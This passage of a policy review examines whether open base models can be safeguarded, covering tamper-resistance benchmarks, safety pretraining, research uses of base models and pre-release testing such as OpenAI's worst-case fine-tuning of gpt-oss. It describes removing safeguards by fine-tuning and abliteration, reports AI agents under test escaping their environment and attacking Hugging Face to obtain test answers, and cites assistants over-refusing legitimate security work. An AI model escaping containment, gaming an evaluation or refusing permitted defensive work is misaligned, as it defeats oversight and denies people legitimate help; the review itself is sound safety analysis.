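Developers of tamper-resistant methods have often reported better results than others could reproduce. Casper and colleagues found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, while the best result in outside tests was only several hundred steps. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues left the tamper-resistant method TAR out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate. They also cited two outside evaluations, which had found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent.

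The broadest recent test, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar conclusion. It applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, including base models, assistants and five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. For each pairing of model and attack, it tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result. An automated judge scored answers from 0 to 1 for compliance, specificity and how convincing they were.

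They counted a result only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge, because an attack can make a model compliant but useless. Without this limit, one attack on Qwen3-8B cut the model's general score from 59% to 18%. Wang and colleagues' measure had no such check.

Every model's harmfulness score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. The defenses included circuit breaking, latent adversarial training and TAR. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the published TAR model scored only about 18% on general knowledge before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Most of that gap came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format.

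The results for base models are a further reason not to rely on their poor instruction-following for protection. Before tampering, the Mistral-7B base model scored 0.31 for harmfulness and its assistant version 0.64, a difference Hossain and colleagues attributed mainly to the base model's poor instruction-following. That protection largely disappeared after tampering, when every undefended model of 7 to 8 billion parameters scored at least 0.86. Neither base models nor assistants consistently resisted tampering better. Qwen3 assistants generally ended up less harmful than their base models, while Llama 3 assistants ended up slightly more harmful, apparently because they gave better answers.

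Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences and added each to three models, including the Llama-3-8B base model. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' general scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, and the models still became harmful under attack.

Some defences helped against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 training steps and data that was only 2% harmful. After tuning, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence might protect a company whose training data contains a few bad examples. On the Llama base model, however, Booster only cut the score from 0.56 to 0.41.

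*TamperBench* tested whether models would comply with harmful requests, not whether they had dangerous knowledge. It therefore doesn't contradict TAR's better results on knowledge, and it provides no evidence about filtering. The finding that filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning comes from the team that built the filter. Given how other defences have fared, that result needs an outside test too. There is more reason to expect it to hold, though, because a filtered model has much less suppressed knowledge to recover.

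### Making pretraining itself safer

If changes made after pretraining are shallow, a developer could try to build good behaviour in from the start. *Deep Ignorance* removed a subject, whereas *Safety Pretraining* tried to shape how a model responds to harmful material in general. Its researchers, led by Maini, scored web text from 0 to 5 for harmfulness and used the scores in several ways:

- They filtered out harmful text.
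- They had a language model rewrite risky text with explanations and context, producing about 100 billion tokens. For example, they turned a web page about a postcard of a lynching into a parent's explanation to a child.
- They turned the most harmful texts into conversations in which an assistant politely refuses a request, and then into educational articles about the moral issues.
- They inserted a tag into harmful passages during pretraining, so that the model would learn to associate the tag with such text. When the model is in use, a program can favour continuations that make the tag unlikely.

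Attacks on the resulting 1.7-billion-parameter model succeeded 8.4% of the time, down from 38.8%. The model scored no lower on standard language tests, but it sometimes refused harmless requests.

These measures are less helpful for an open base model than the figures suggest. The program that steers by the tag is separate from the weights, so a user can leave it out. Training on refusal conversations also makes the model more like an assistant before post-training begins. That may be acceptable to a company that wants an assistant in the end, but less so to someone who wants a neutral model of text.

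O'Brien and colleagues also attacked filtered and unfiltered versions of two small instruction-tuned models from the project. The filtered versions were only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning on average, and they were substantially less resistant to few-shot prompts. A developer who relied on this kind of filtering to prevent in-context misuse could therefore make it worse.

The tests leave open how well the whole approach works. O'Brien and colleagues describe the safer model only as filtered, so the results may not apply to a model trained with all the rewriting, refusals and tags. They also caution against extending the findings to large models. Circuit breaking was effective on these models, which suggests that it can suppress harmful behaviour as well as specialist knowledge. But the models had instruction training, so this is only indirect evidence about how a base model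 would respond to requests like those of Wang and colleagues.

### Combining safeguards

Filtering and circuit breaking have different weaknesses, so O'Brien and colleagues combined them. The combination protected against a wider range of attacks than any other safeguard they tested. It resisted few-shot prompts, withstood direct interference with the activations better than filtering alone, and may have been slightly better against fine-tuning. Like every other defence, it failed against fine-tuning together with supplied information.

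Circuit breaking is likely to fail once somebody fine-tunes the model, even for an innocent purpose, which leaves only the filter. Combining the two is therefore most useful against unskilled users who run the model as they downloaded it.

A developer can give a finished base model some protection without turning it into an assistant, and circuit breaking is the best-tested way to do so. It takes few resources to add and makes sense as an extra layer on a subject such as hazardous biology, where few users need the blocked material. It does not justify releasing a model that would otherwise be too dangerous, because anyone who can fine-tune the model can remove the safeguard.

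The table scores the safeguards against Wang and colleagues' three requirements, with tamper resistance added as a fourth.

| Safeguard | Blocks misuse through examples | Preserves quality | Leaves the model adaptable | Withstands malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering a dangerous subject | Partly: the model lacks facts but can use any in the prompt | Yes, outside the filtered subject | Yes, and the safeguard survives harmless fine-tuning | Best result so far, but not yet confirmed by outsiders |
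| Circuit breaking | Yes, in tests on biology | Mostly, but it also blocks legitimate work on the subject | Yes, but harmless fine-tuning removes the safeguard | No |
| Circuit breaking with latent adversarial training | Yes, and slightly better against some prompts | Much like circuit breaking alone | Yes, with the same problem | No |
| Tamper-resistant training (TAR) | Unknown: not designed for this | No: large losses on other subjects | Doubtful, since it starts from a weakened model | Partly for knowledge, poorly for refusals |
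| Earlier unlearning (RMU) | Unknown for few-shot prompts | Yes: loses less than two points on other subjects | Unknown | No |
| Safety-oriented pretraining | Poorly: filtered models did worse than unfiltered ones | Yes on standard tests, with some needless refusals | Partly: the model is already more like an assistant | Only slightly better than ordinary pretraining |
| Filtering with circuit breaking | Yes, the widest coverage | Mostly, with the same limits on legitimate work | Yes, but only the filter is likely to survive | About as well as filtering, perhaps slightly better |

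## What researchers and developers need base models for

Wang and colleagues give two reasons for keeping base models open, even though most developers who publish one also publish an assistant. Companies avoid the cost of training from scratch and get a model that is easier to adapt. Researchers can work on alignment, the training that makes a model act as people intend, without paying for pretraining. The paper gives no figures for either reason, but later work provides some.

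### Adapting a model to a language or field

Pretraining even one of the small models in *Deep Ignorance* would cost roughly $47,000 at the rental price O'Brien and colleagues assumed for their attacks. Continuing to train an existing base model is much cheaper than pretraining a new one. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of open models from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre. The team trained the first version on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. To add images, audio and a longer context window, the team trained the 70-billion-parameter model on another 2 trillion tokens, about 13% of the original amount.

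The team then did its own post-training, part of it guided by a published charter of values. It also released the new base models, so a group that wants the language coverage but disagrees with the charter can start from them and write its own rules. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) did something similar on a small scale, further training the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic documents meant to instil compassion.

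An open-weight assistant would be good enough for many adaptations. Tse and colleagues list better support for neglected languages, offline use and control over sensitive data among the benefits of open weights, and an open-weight assistant can provide all of these. Its refusals are also easy to remove. But post-training changes more than refusals. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined why Llama-3.1-8B agrees with wrong answers that a user suggests. Most of the components responsible were already in the base model, but post-training amplified those that carry the user's opinion and barely changed those that retrieve the right answer. A company that builds on the assistant starts with this stronger tendency to agree, and removing the refusals would probably not fix it.

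### Studying what post-training changes

Researchers need base models to find out what post-training changes. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with reinforcement learning and compared the trained model with the original on 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American competition. Training raised the share of correct answers from 10.00% to 19.32%.

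Zhang and colleagues then ran both models side by side. The base model wrote the answer, but wherever the two models' first choices for the next token differed, the program used the trained model's choice. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised the score to 18.44%. They measured each such intervention by the share of the improvement it recovered:

R = (score with the intervention − base score) / (trained model's score − base score)

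When the base model took 4% of its tokens from the trained model, it recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making it begin its answer with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35%. The base model's score appears in both the numerator and denominator of R, the fraction of the gain recovered, so nobody could calculate R if the developer had published only the assistant.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Longer training added some real reasoning ability, but much of the gain came from bringing out ability the base model already had. Both results concern mathematics and small models, but they matter for release decisions because they suggest that an attacker with a base model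 has more of the assistant's ability than its first answers show.

### Developing alignment methods

Some new alignment methods act on the base model before post-training. One is alignment midtraining, which continues pretraining on documents that describe how an AI should behave. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested it on open base models with up to 110 billion parameters.

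Researchers invented a job in which a model assigns ships to trade routes, either by following a charter of rules or by maximising profit. They trained GLM-4.5-Air's base model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, gave it ordinary instruction training, and then showed it 8,192 worked examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%. Both versions endorsed the charter about equally in conversation, so a developer who only talked to the model would have missed the change.

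Baines and colleagues warn that AI companies may use better versions of the method. Companies seldom publish their recipes, and outsiders can check such a method only if they have a base model to try it on. The model's size also matters, because the smallest one Baines and colleagues tried, with 4 billion parameters, behaved the same however much midtraining it got. A team with access only to small base models might have concluded that the method does nothing.

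### Interpretability and training data

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity to learn how it produces its behaviour. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) recorded the activations of three assistant models while they answered normally and while they played hundreds of other characters. The difference between the average activations in these two conditions gave a direction that represents acting as the assistant.

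The researchers then pushed the activations of two base models in that direction and had the models complete openings such as "My job is to". The completions more often described the speaker as a therapist or consultant and less often gave the speaker a religious purpose. These results, which an experiment on assistants alone could not have produced, suggest that post-training builds the assistant largely out of helpful human characters the model learned in pretraining.

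To trace a model's behaviour to its source, researchers may need its training text or checkpoints (copies saved during pretraining) as well as the final base model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked in checkpoints for directions that represent character traits. In OLMo 3, the directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. In Apertus, they were already present at the earliest available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, trace a model's outputs back to its training text, which contains trillions of tokens.

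Researchers can also learn how a set of documents affects a model by training models with and without it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used this approach to study how text about AI in the training data affects a model's behavior. Adding positive text about AI produced most of the improvement, and also filtering the existing text gave only marginal gains. A developer who tried the two measures only together could not have known which one worked.

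Research on safeguards needs base models for the same reason. O'Brien and colleagues released their unfiltered model alongside the filtered ones and versions with circuit breaking. Anyone can attack these models, compare unlearning methods on them, or study how a model that never learned a subject differs internally from one that suppresses it. The release added little risk because the models are weak. O'Brien and colleagues call for a more capable set, which would be more informative, but its unfiltered model would also be more useful to an attacker.

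### What filtering takes from legitimate users

The best measurements of how filtering harms useful abilities come from medicine. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They compared dropping whole documents with hiding only the medical tokens inside them. For the same loss of medical ability, dropping documents left their models worse at predicting biology papers than hiding tokens did. Removing text by mistake therefore harms the neighbouring field, and a more precise filter reduces that harm.

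In the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, this side effect was too small to show up in exam scores for biology or other subjects, but the loss of medical knowledge was severe. Models trained with token filtering scored about as well as random guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, and an automated judge rated their answers to patients' questions as about ten times less correct. A filter for a dangerous subject is meant to cause such a loss, but vaccine researchers would lose the same knowledge as attackers.

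Specialists may be able to restore some of it. In *DETER* (2026), which also used medicine as its test subject, the largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. That is about the length of 16 documents from the collection O'Brien and colleagues used in their attacks. If this held for hazardous biology, filtering would be only a small obstacle for vetted specialists, but also for attackers.

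This seems to conflict with the finding that filtered models resisted 300 million tokens of retraining, but the studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it could answer questions. The *DETER* figure is therefore weak evidence that a specialist, or an attacker, could recover the facts so easily.

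*DETER* also proposes a stronger method that trains the model against the unwanted subject during pretraining. With this method, the retraining needed rose to about 2.1 million tokens. Labelling mistakes also become more harmful, because the model may be trained against useful text that the classifier wrongly flags, instead of just not learning from it.

Rathi and Radford found that models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. In other fields, filtering could still make it harder to teach a model which questions to refuse.

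### Defenders and the Hugging Face intrusion

Security filters could hinder defenders, who need to understand attacks, but there is little direct evidence of this. Researchers have measured more thoroughly how refusals hinder defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that assistants refused 43.8% of legitimate requests for help making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those for help analysing malware. Explaining that the work was authorised made refusals more likely.

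In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the main site for publishing open models. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026), the intruders were OpenAI models being tested on their hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off their safeguards. The models escaped from the test environment and attacked Hugging Face to find the test answers.

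When Hugging Face began investigating a security incident, it had a log of more than 17,000 actions and wanted AI agents to reconstruct what had happened. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it first tried leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving its systems.

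The incident is good evidence that defenders benefit from capable models they can run themselves, but it provides very little evidence about base models. GLM-5.2 is a post-trained assistant, and the work involved agents sifting through thousands of log entries, which a base model would probably have done badly. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

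The case is more relevant to data filtering. A model trained without any attack code might have been worse at interpreting the log, even if it never refused. Nobody appears to have tested this. Moonshot's filter left most of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skill intact, so it probably hindered defenders less than Tencent's broader filter.

### What other restrictions cost

Researchers have measured some drawbacks of safeguards in the weights, such as the drop in performance on other subjects that TAR causes. These safeguards could also distort experiments. Ordinary fine-tuning undoes circuit breaking, so if a protected base model's biology scores rose after post-training, a researcher could not easily tell how much of the gain came from learning and how much from the safeguard wearing off. Circuit breaking also scrambles the activations that interpretability researchers want to study. Both problems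 follow from how circuit breaking works, but no published study appears to have measured how much they would distort results.

How much gated access hinders research depends on the conditions users must meet. Apertus users have to accept a use policy before downloading, which should exclude very few people. A developer that accepted only applicants from recognised institutions would exclude independent researchers and many students, though nobody seems to have counted how many people such rules affect. The effect on replication could be more serious. Because outsiders could get the weights, they were able to attack several tamper-resistant safeguards and found them weaker than reported. A developer that chose its own testers could reject the people most likely to find a flaw, and others could not repeat the approved testers' work.

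Withholding base models has already limited research. *The Assistant Axis* studied three assistants but ran its base-model experiment only on the families with open base weights, which left out Qwen 3 32B. Without a base model for comparison, researchers may also wrongly blame post-training for an assistant's errors. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) found that assistants from seven families often got the direction of differences between groups of people wrong, and that the base models did no better. Post-training made a clear difference in only one family, where it improved the results.

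Most of these studies used small or older models, so researchers could still have done them if only the most capable base models had been restricted. Such a restriction would leave researchers less certain about the strongest systems, because a method that has no effect on a small model can change a larger one, as the midtraining experiments showed.

### Publishing filtered and unfiltered versions

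A developer could publish a filtered base model and give vetted researchers the unfiltered version. Companies already do something similar with hosted models. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their most capable hacking models to members of trusted-access programmes.

A base model trained without hazardous biology should serve most of the researchers described here nearly as well as a complete one, because the experiments on mathematics, ship dispatching and the assistant's character don't depend on that material. For researchers studying the effect of training data, a matched pair of filtered and complete models would be better than a single model. A translator or a law firm would rarely notice that the biology was missing.

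People who work on the filtered subject would be less satisfied. A biosecurity researcher without an institutional affiliation might get neither the unfiltered model nor the removed documents. A security team could not wait for approval during an attack, so it would have to apply in advance. Hugging Face now similarly advises defenders to have a model ready before an incident.

Training both versions from scratch, as O'Brien and colleagues did, would also nearly double the pretraining cost of a large commercial model. A cheaper way is to train the filtered model first, publish it, and continue training a private copy on the removed documents. The private copy would give vetted biologists the knowledge they need, but comparing the two versions would be a poorer experiment because they would differ in the amount and order of their training as well as its content.

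The arrangement also depends on keeping the unfiltered weights private, and a single vetted user could leak them. Restricting researchers to using the model on the developer's servers would reduce that risk, but interpretability researchers would still need access to the activations, and many experiments would require permission to train the model.

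## Testing a base model before its release

Before publishing a base model, a developer needs to know what other people could do with it. Developers usually test an assistant's safety by sending it harmful requests and counting how many it refuses. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this test is flawed when the weights are open, because it covers only the released version and a determined attacker may use an altered one.

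### What refusal counts miss

A count of harmful answers is even less informative for a base model. A low count may only mean that the model is bad at answering questions, and any refusals are a by-product of its pretraining data. A different prompt can change how well the model answers and how often it refuses, so the count doesn't measure how much it has learned.

The Apertus 1.5 models illustrate that refusals have little to do with knowledge. Xu and colleagues measured both after each stage of post-training. On a set of requests that look harmful but are mostly benign, the 8-billion-parameter model refused 3.6% after the first stage and 81.5% after the last. Meanwhile, its score on WMDP, a multiple-choice test on hazardous subjects, rose slightly, from 51.7% to 53.4%. Removing the refusals would therefore leave a model with at least as much hazardous knowledge as it had after the first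 stage.

The released version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After Wallace and colleagues trained it not to refuse and gave it extra training in biology, it scored higher than human experts.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and supplied material

A tester therefore has to measure what a base model can do under conditions that an attacker could create, at a minimum with a competent prompt, with further training, and with access to documents or tools. O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models under all three conditions.

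Competent prompting includes worked examples and suitable settings for choosing the next token, since base models do much worse without them. Results also depend on which examples the prompt contains, so one run is not enough. O'Brien and colleagues ran their few-shot test three times and reported the average and the spread. They relied mostly on multiple-choice questions, which suit base models because the tester can compare the probabilities of the possible answers without needing the model to follow instructions or write a fluent reply.

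Fine-tuning tests should include harmless training as well as harmful training, because harmless training is enough to undo some safeguards. The tester also has to do some post-training on a base model, because a capable group that downloads it will probably do the same. Wallace and colleagues expected only targeted gains from fine-tuning gpt-oss, because OpenAI had already given it extensive reinforcement learning. A base model has had none, so its score before fine-tuning may underestimate what it could do afterwards by much more.

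Tests with documents show whether the model can use information it never learned. Tests with tools, such as a web browser, are harder to run on a base model, which may fail only because it can't produce the right format. To measure its potential as an agent, a tester would first have to train it to use the tools.

The tester should also try fine-tuning and supplied documents together, because an attacker can combine them. A model that passes each test separately may still fail the combined one, which defeated every safeguard in *Deep Ignorance*.

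The free software in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* estimates how much more dangerous a model becomes when someone strips its safeguards, by comparing the two versions. This difference is useful for an assistant but misleading for an ordinary base model, which has no safeguards to strip. Its "safety gap" would be close to zero however dangerous it was. The better measure for a base model is its dangerous ability compared with that of models already available.

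Testers also have to decide which attacker they are imitating. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* argues that they should specify this before testing, and proposes six attributes for describing the attacker: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. If testers don't specify the attacker, two developers can both report that fine-tuning added little, even though one spent an afternoon on it and the other a month.

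Even a careful test gives only a lower limit on how dangerous a model could be, because somebody else may find a better method. The same work cites David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but can't show it to be safe. A bad result is therefore a stronger reason to withhold a model than a good result is to release it.

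### A benchmark that rewards long answers

A test score can also overstate what a model knows. WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP, is a public set of expert-written questions on knowledge related to biological threats, and researchers widely use it to judge safeguards. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%.

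The size of this error is easier to see after the standard correction for guessing, which estimates the share of answers a model really knows:

k = (s − c) / (1 − c)

Here s is the score and c is the score expected by chance. With s = 0.46 and c = 0.25, k is 0.28. A model that knew no biology but preferred long answers would seem to know more than a quarter of the material.

Because of this error, a filter that worked perfectly might seem to have missed some hazardous material, since the filtered model would still score well above 25%. A comparison between two models might also reflect exam skill rather than hazardous knowledge. The WMDP scores of the Apertus models rose by about two points from version 1.0 to version 1.5, along with their general ability, and better guessing alone could explain such a small change.

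In one of two repairs, O'Brien and colleagues gave three other language models the answer options without the questions and dropped every item that those models could still guess correctly. This left 868 questions. It removed the shortcuts that these three models used, though another model might use others.

The other repair is the cloze format, which scores each answer without showing the model the others. A common measure of how well a model predicts an answer is perplexity:

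PPL(a | q) = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(aᵢ | q, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁))

In this formula, q is the question, a is an answer of n tokens, and aᵢ is its i-th token. The answer with the lowest perplexity counts as the model's choice. Without the division by n, a longer answer would almost never be chosen, because its probability is the product of more token probabilities. Suppose one answer has two tokens with a probability of 0.3 each, and another has six tokens with a probability of 0.5 each. The short answer has the higher total probability (0.09 against about 0.016), but the long one has the lower perplexity (2 against about 3.3) and is therefore chosen.

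This version has 1,076 questions because O'Brien and colleagues had to leave out those that make sense only when all the options are shown, such as ones with "all of the above" as an answer. A model that knows a fact may still give a low probability to the exact wording of the answer, so a chance-level score on this version is good evidence of ignorance but not proof. O'Brien and colleagues reported results for both repaired versions, which is safer than relying on either alone.

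After both repairs, WMDP-Bio still tests factual recall, and a model could score well without being able to help anyone through a long piece of laboratory work. Public questions can also end up in a model's training data, and the benchmark is then no longer a fair test of that model. Wallace and colleagues included WMDP's biology questions in their training data and used other tests to evaluate their model.

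### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues, all at OpenAI, studied how dangerous gpt-oss could become if a skilled attacker retrained it. They started from a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b that had already been post-trained as an assistant, so this was not a test of a base model. Their hypothetical attacker had machine-learning expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least $1 million. This attacker could do extensive further post-training but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

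The researchers made one version of the model by continuing reinforcement learning with a reward for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and its general ability stayed about the same. They then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on relevant tasks with a web browser, and for hacking, on capture-the-flag exercises, which are security competitions built around deliberately vulnerable systems.

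The fine-tuned model scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, across OpenAI's internal tests taken together. The biology results were more mixed in detail.

| Compared with | Biology result for fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| o3 without refusals, on OpenAI's tests | One point better on one test, worse on the rest |
| o3, on tests by the nonprofit SecureBio | About the same on average |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing, on SecureBio's tests | Roughly 3 to 5 points better |
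| DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, on OpenAI's tests | Usually the best, with a clear lead on one test and little or none on others |
| Human experts | Better on some written questions, worse at finding errors in laboratory protocols |

OpenAI based its case for release on two findings. First, even the retrained gpt-oss did not generally surpass o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the "High" level for biology in its safety policy. A model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Second, other open models came close to the released gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to what people could already do in biology but would not greatly advance it, and they report that this contributed to the decision to publish.

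Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open models they compared with gpt-oss or give them the same tools, and they acknowledge that this underestimates those models. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to risk, so the bias doesn't weaken the case for release.

The comparison with o3 is the weaker part. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviewed the study's methods, noted that o3 had already beaten the experts on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, which tests finding errors in laboratory protocols. The comparison therefore seemed to depend heavily on ProtocolQA, and an earlier version of that test had overestimated how well models did. OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models after METR asked for extra checks.

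METR also asked for clear criteria for reaching the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not disclose them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders therefore can't check how close o3 was to the High level, though they can check that gpt-oss was close to o3.

METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine, while METR counted eight as implemented and one of the urgent ones as only partly addressed. OpenAI most often followed the recommendations to work harder at bringing out the model's abilities, adopting five of seven. It adopted only two of the six for additional tests. The review was limited to recommendations that were feasible within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its published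 account. It says the approval process led to one material edit and did not change its conclusions.

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is still a much better example of how to test a model than a refusal count. OpenAI specified the attacker, made a serious attempt at the attack and compared the result with what was already available. A developer could test a base model the same way by first adding the kind of post-training that gpt-oss had already received. That would cost more, and the result would depend more on the tester's skill. Either result would reflect the training methods available at the time of the test. The gpt-oss weights remain available, and someone using the training methods of 2026 might get more capability out of them than OpenAI did in 2025.

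### How the Apertus team tested without refusals

The Apertus project had far fewer resources than OpenAI but started from the same premise. Xu and colleagues argue that testers have to judge a model's usefulness for harm separately from its willingness to help, because later training can remove refusals. They therefore made an "abliterated" version of each candidate for release by suppressing the internal signal behind refusals. They tested these versions by hand alongside the ordinary ones, in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, and a bad result could stop the release.

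Three outside organisations also received early access, including to the altered models. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a security company, tested the models' hacking ability. Spiez Laboratory, part of the Swiss civil protection office, tested their knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Cyber-Defence Campus, part of the Swiss defence ministry, assessed the overall risk.

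Xu and colleagues' own weapons test assumed a moderately skilled person working at home. Without refusals, the models produced realistic-looking instructions, but none of those examined contained enough information to succeed or added anything to what was on the web. Orange Cyberdefense found that the models were of limited use for hacking and performed well below other common open models. The altered Apertus models complied with requests for help with sexual abuse no more readily than altered models of the same size that anyone could already download. These last two findings compare the models directly with existing tools, and Tse and colleagues say most current evaluations still fail to do this systematically.

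In one test, which resembled the misuse that Wang and colleagues studied, the team used few-shot prompts to produce false biographies and social media posts in less common languages. None of the text escaped free online detectors of AI writing. This result is only weakly reassuring because few readers run a detector, so a post that one would catch can still mislead them.

The home-based scenario also left out biological and nuclear weapons, on the grounds that they need specialised equipment or materials. Xu and colleagues consider those tests less important for a medium-sized model than for a frontier one. They keep the detailed criteria private because publishing them could help an attacker, and offer the full review on request. Withholding the criteria is reasonable, but it means most readers can't check the results.

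The manual tests covered the post-trained candidates and their altered versions. The published account mentions no separate test of the base models, which the project also released, and no attempt like OpenAI's to train in new dangerous abilities. An assistant without refusals is often a good substitute for its base model, but post-training can damage abilities. On HELMET, a test of work with long documents, the 8-billion-parameter base model scored 36.5% with about 128,000 tokens of text, while the finished assistant scored 23.1%. The assistant did better with short texts, and the 70-billion-parameter assistant beat its base model even at the longest length. A tester who examined only the smaller assistant could underestimate what its base model can do with many supplied papers.

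### How few developers publish such tests

Most developers appear to do less than either of these teams. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They argue that existing evaluation practices were largely designed for closed models and overlook risks specific to open ones, and they propose "proportional evaluation" approaches to fill the gap. Only one family met all of the approaches numbered PE1 to PE4, and most met none of them.

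The count is by family, so it doesn't show how often anyone tested a base model on its own. The figure for base models could well be lower, since developers usually start by testing the assistant that most people will use.

A model may have been tested even if no results were published. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT, a government-affiliated research institute, released tests of 15 Chinese models in July 2025. The institute's tests had found high risks in some Chinese models, but most of the reported results were anonymous. Anonymous results can show that an industry has a problem, but they don't help someone decide whether a particular model is safe to publish or build on.

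### Who should pay for the tests

OpenAI can afford to imitate an attacker with a million-dollar budget, but a university or a small company may not be able to. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Lahav and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for deciding when regulators may fairly demand a test. According to Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper*, a summary by the security company that Lahav heads, the method weighs a test against its burden on the developer, including computing costs, staff effort and disruption. One condition is that the test must be suitable. A refusal count for a base model would not meet this condition, so the method would rule it out even if it were cheap.

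Testing takes little compute relative to pretraining, at least for small models. Each fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* took 34 chip-hours, roughly 0.2% of the 15,600 or so used to pretrain the model. The Apertus project had an allocation of 9 million chip-hours. One percent of that, or 90,000 hours, would be enough for about 260 attacks of the same length on a 70-billion-parameter model, if the compute needed grows in proportion to the model's size. Whoever funds pretraining could reasonably set aside a share for testing from the start.

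Expertise is harder to budget for. A physics department that trains a language model may have nobody who can judge whether an answer about a pathogen is correct, and it should not have to collect dangerous material to find out. Swiss public laboratories supplied some of this expertise for Apertus, but developers elsewhere may not have that option. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that the American government's voluntary review programme apparently excludes open-weight models. Government bodies test some open models after publication, as AISI and CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but by then the developer can no longer withhold the weights.

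The amount of testing should depend on what the model can do, not the size of its developer. Tse and colleagues would reserve the most intensive testing and outside audits for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and use standard tests for those that match them. A university whose base model is clearly weaker than several open models could stop after a cheap comparison with them, using a few worked examples and a short fine-tuning run. A small company whose model is ahead of every other open model should have to do much more, even if that means finding outside money or delaying the release.

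Public funding would be most useful for work that many developers can share. A government laboratory could fine-tune the leading open models once, test them privately, and keep the results as a common baseline. Each new developer would then have to fine-tune and test only its own model, and the comparison would be fairer than OpenAI's, in which only gpt-oss received the extra training. The laboratory could also employ the biologists and security experts and run the most sensitive tests itself. Developers that sell their models could pay a fee, while universities could use the service for free. The laboratory would also be more independent than METR was, provided that developers could not veto what it published.

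## Release channels and the conditions developers set

After testing a base model, a developer has to decide who gets it and in what form. It can let anyone download the weights, send them only to approved users, offer access through its own servers, or open access in stages. It can also publish only the assistant built from the base model, or publish nothing. Tse and colleagues place these options on a spectrum and think the question is often which option suits a model rather than whether to release it at all.

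### Open downloads and approved downloads

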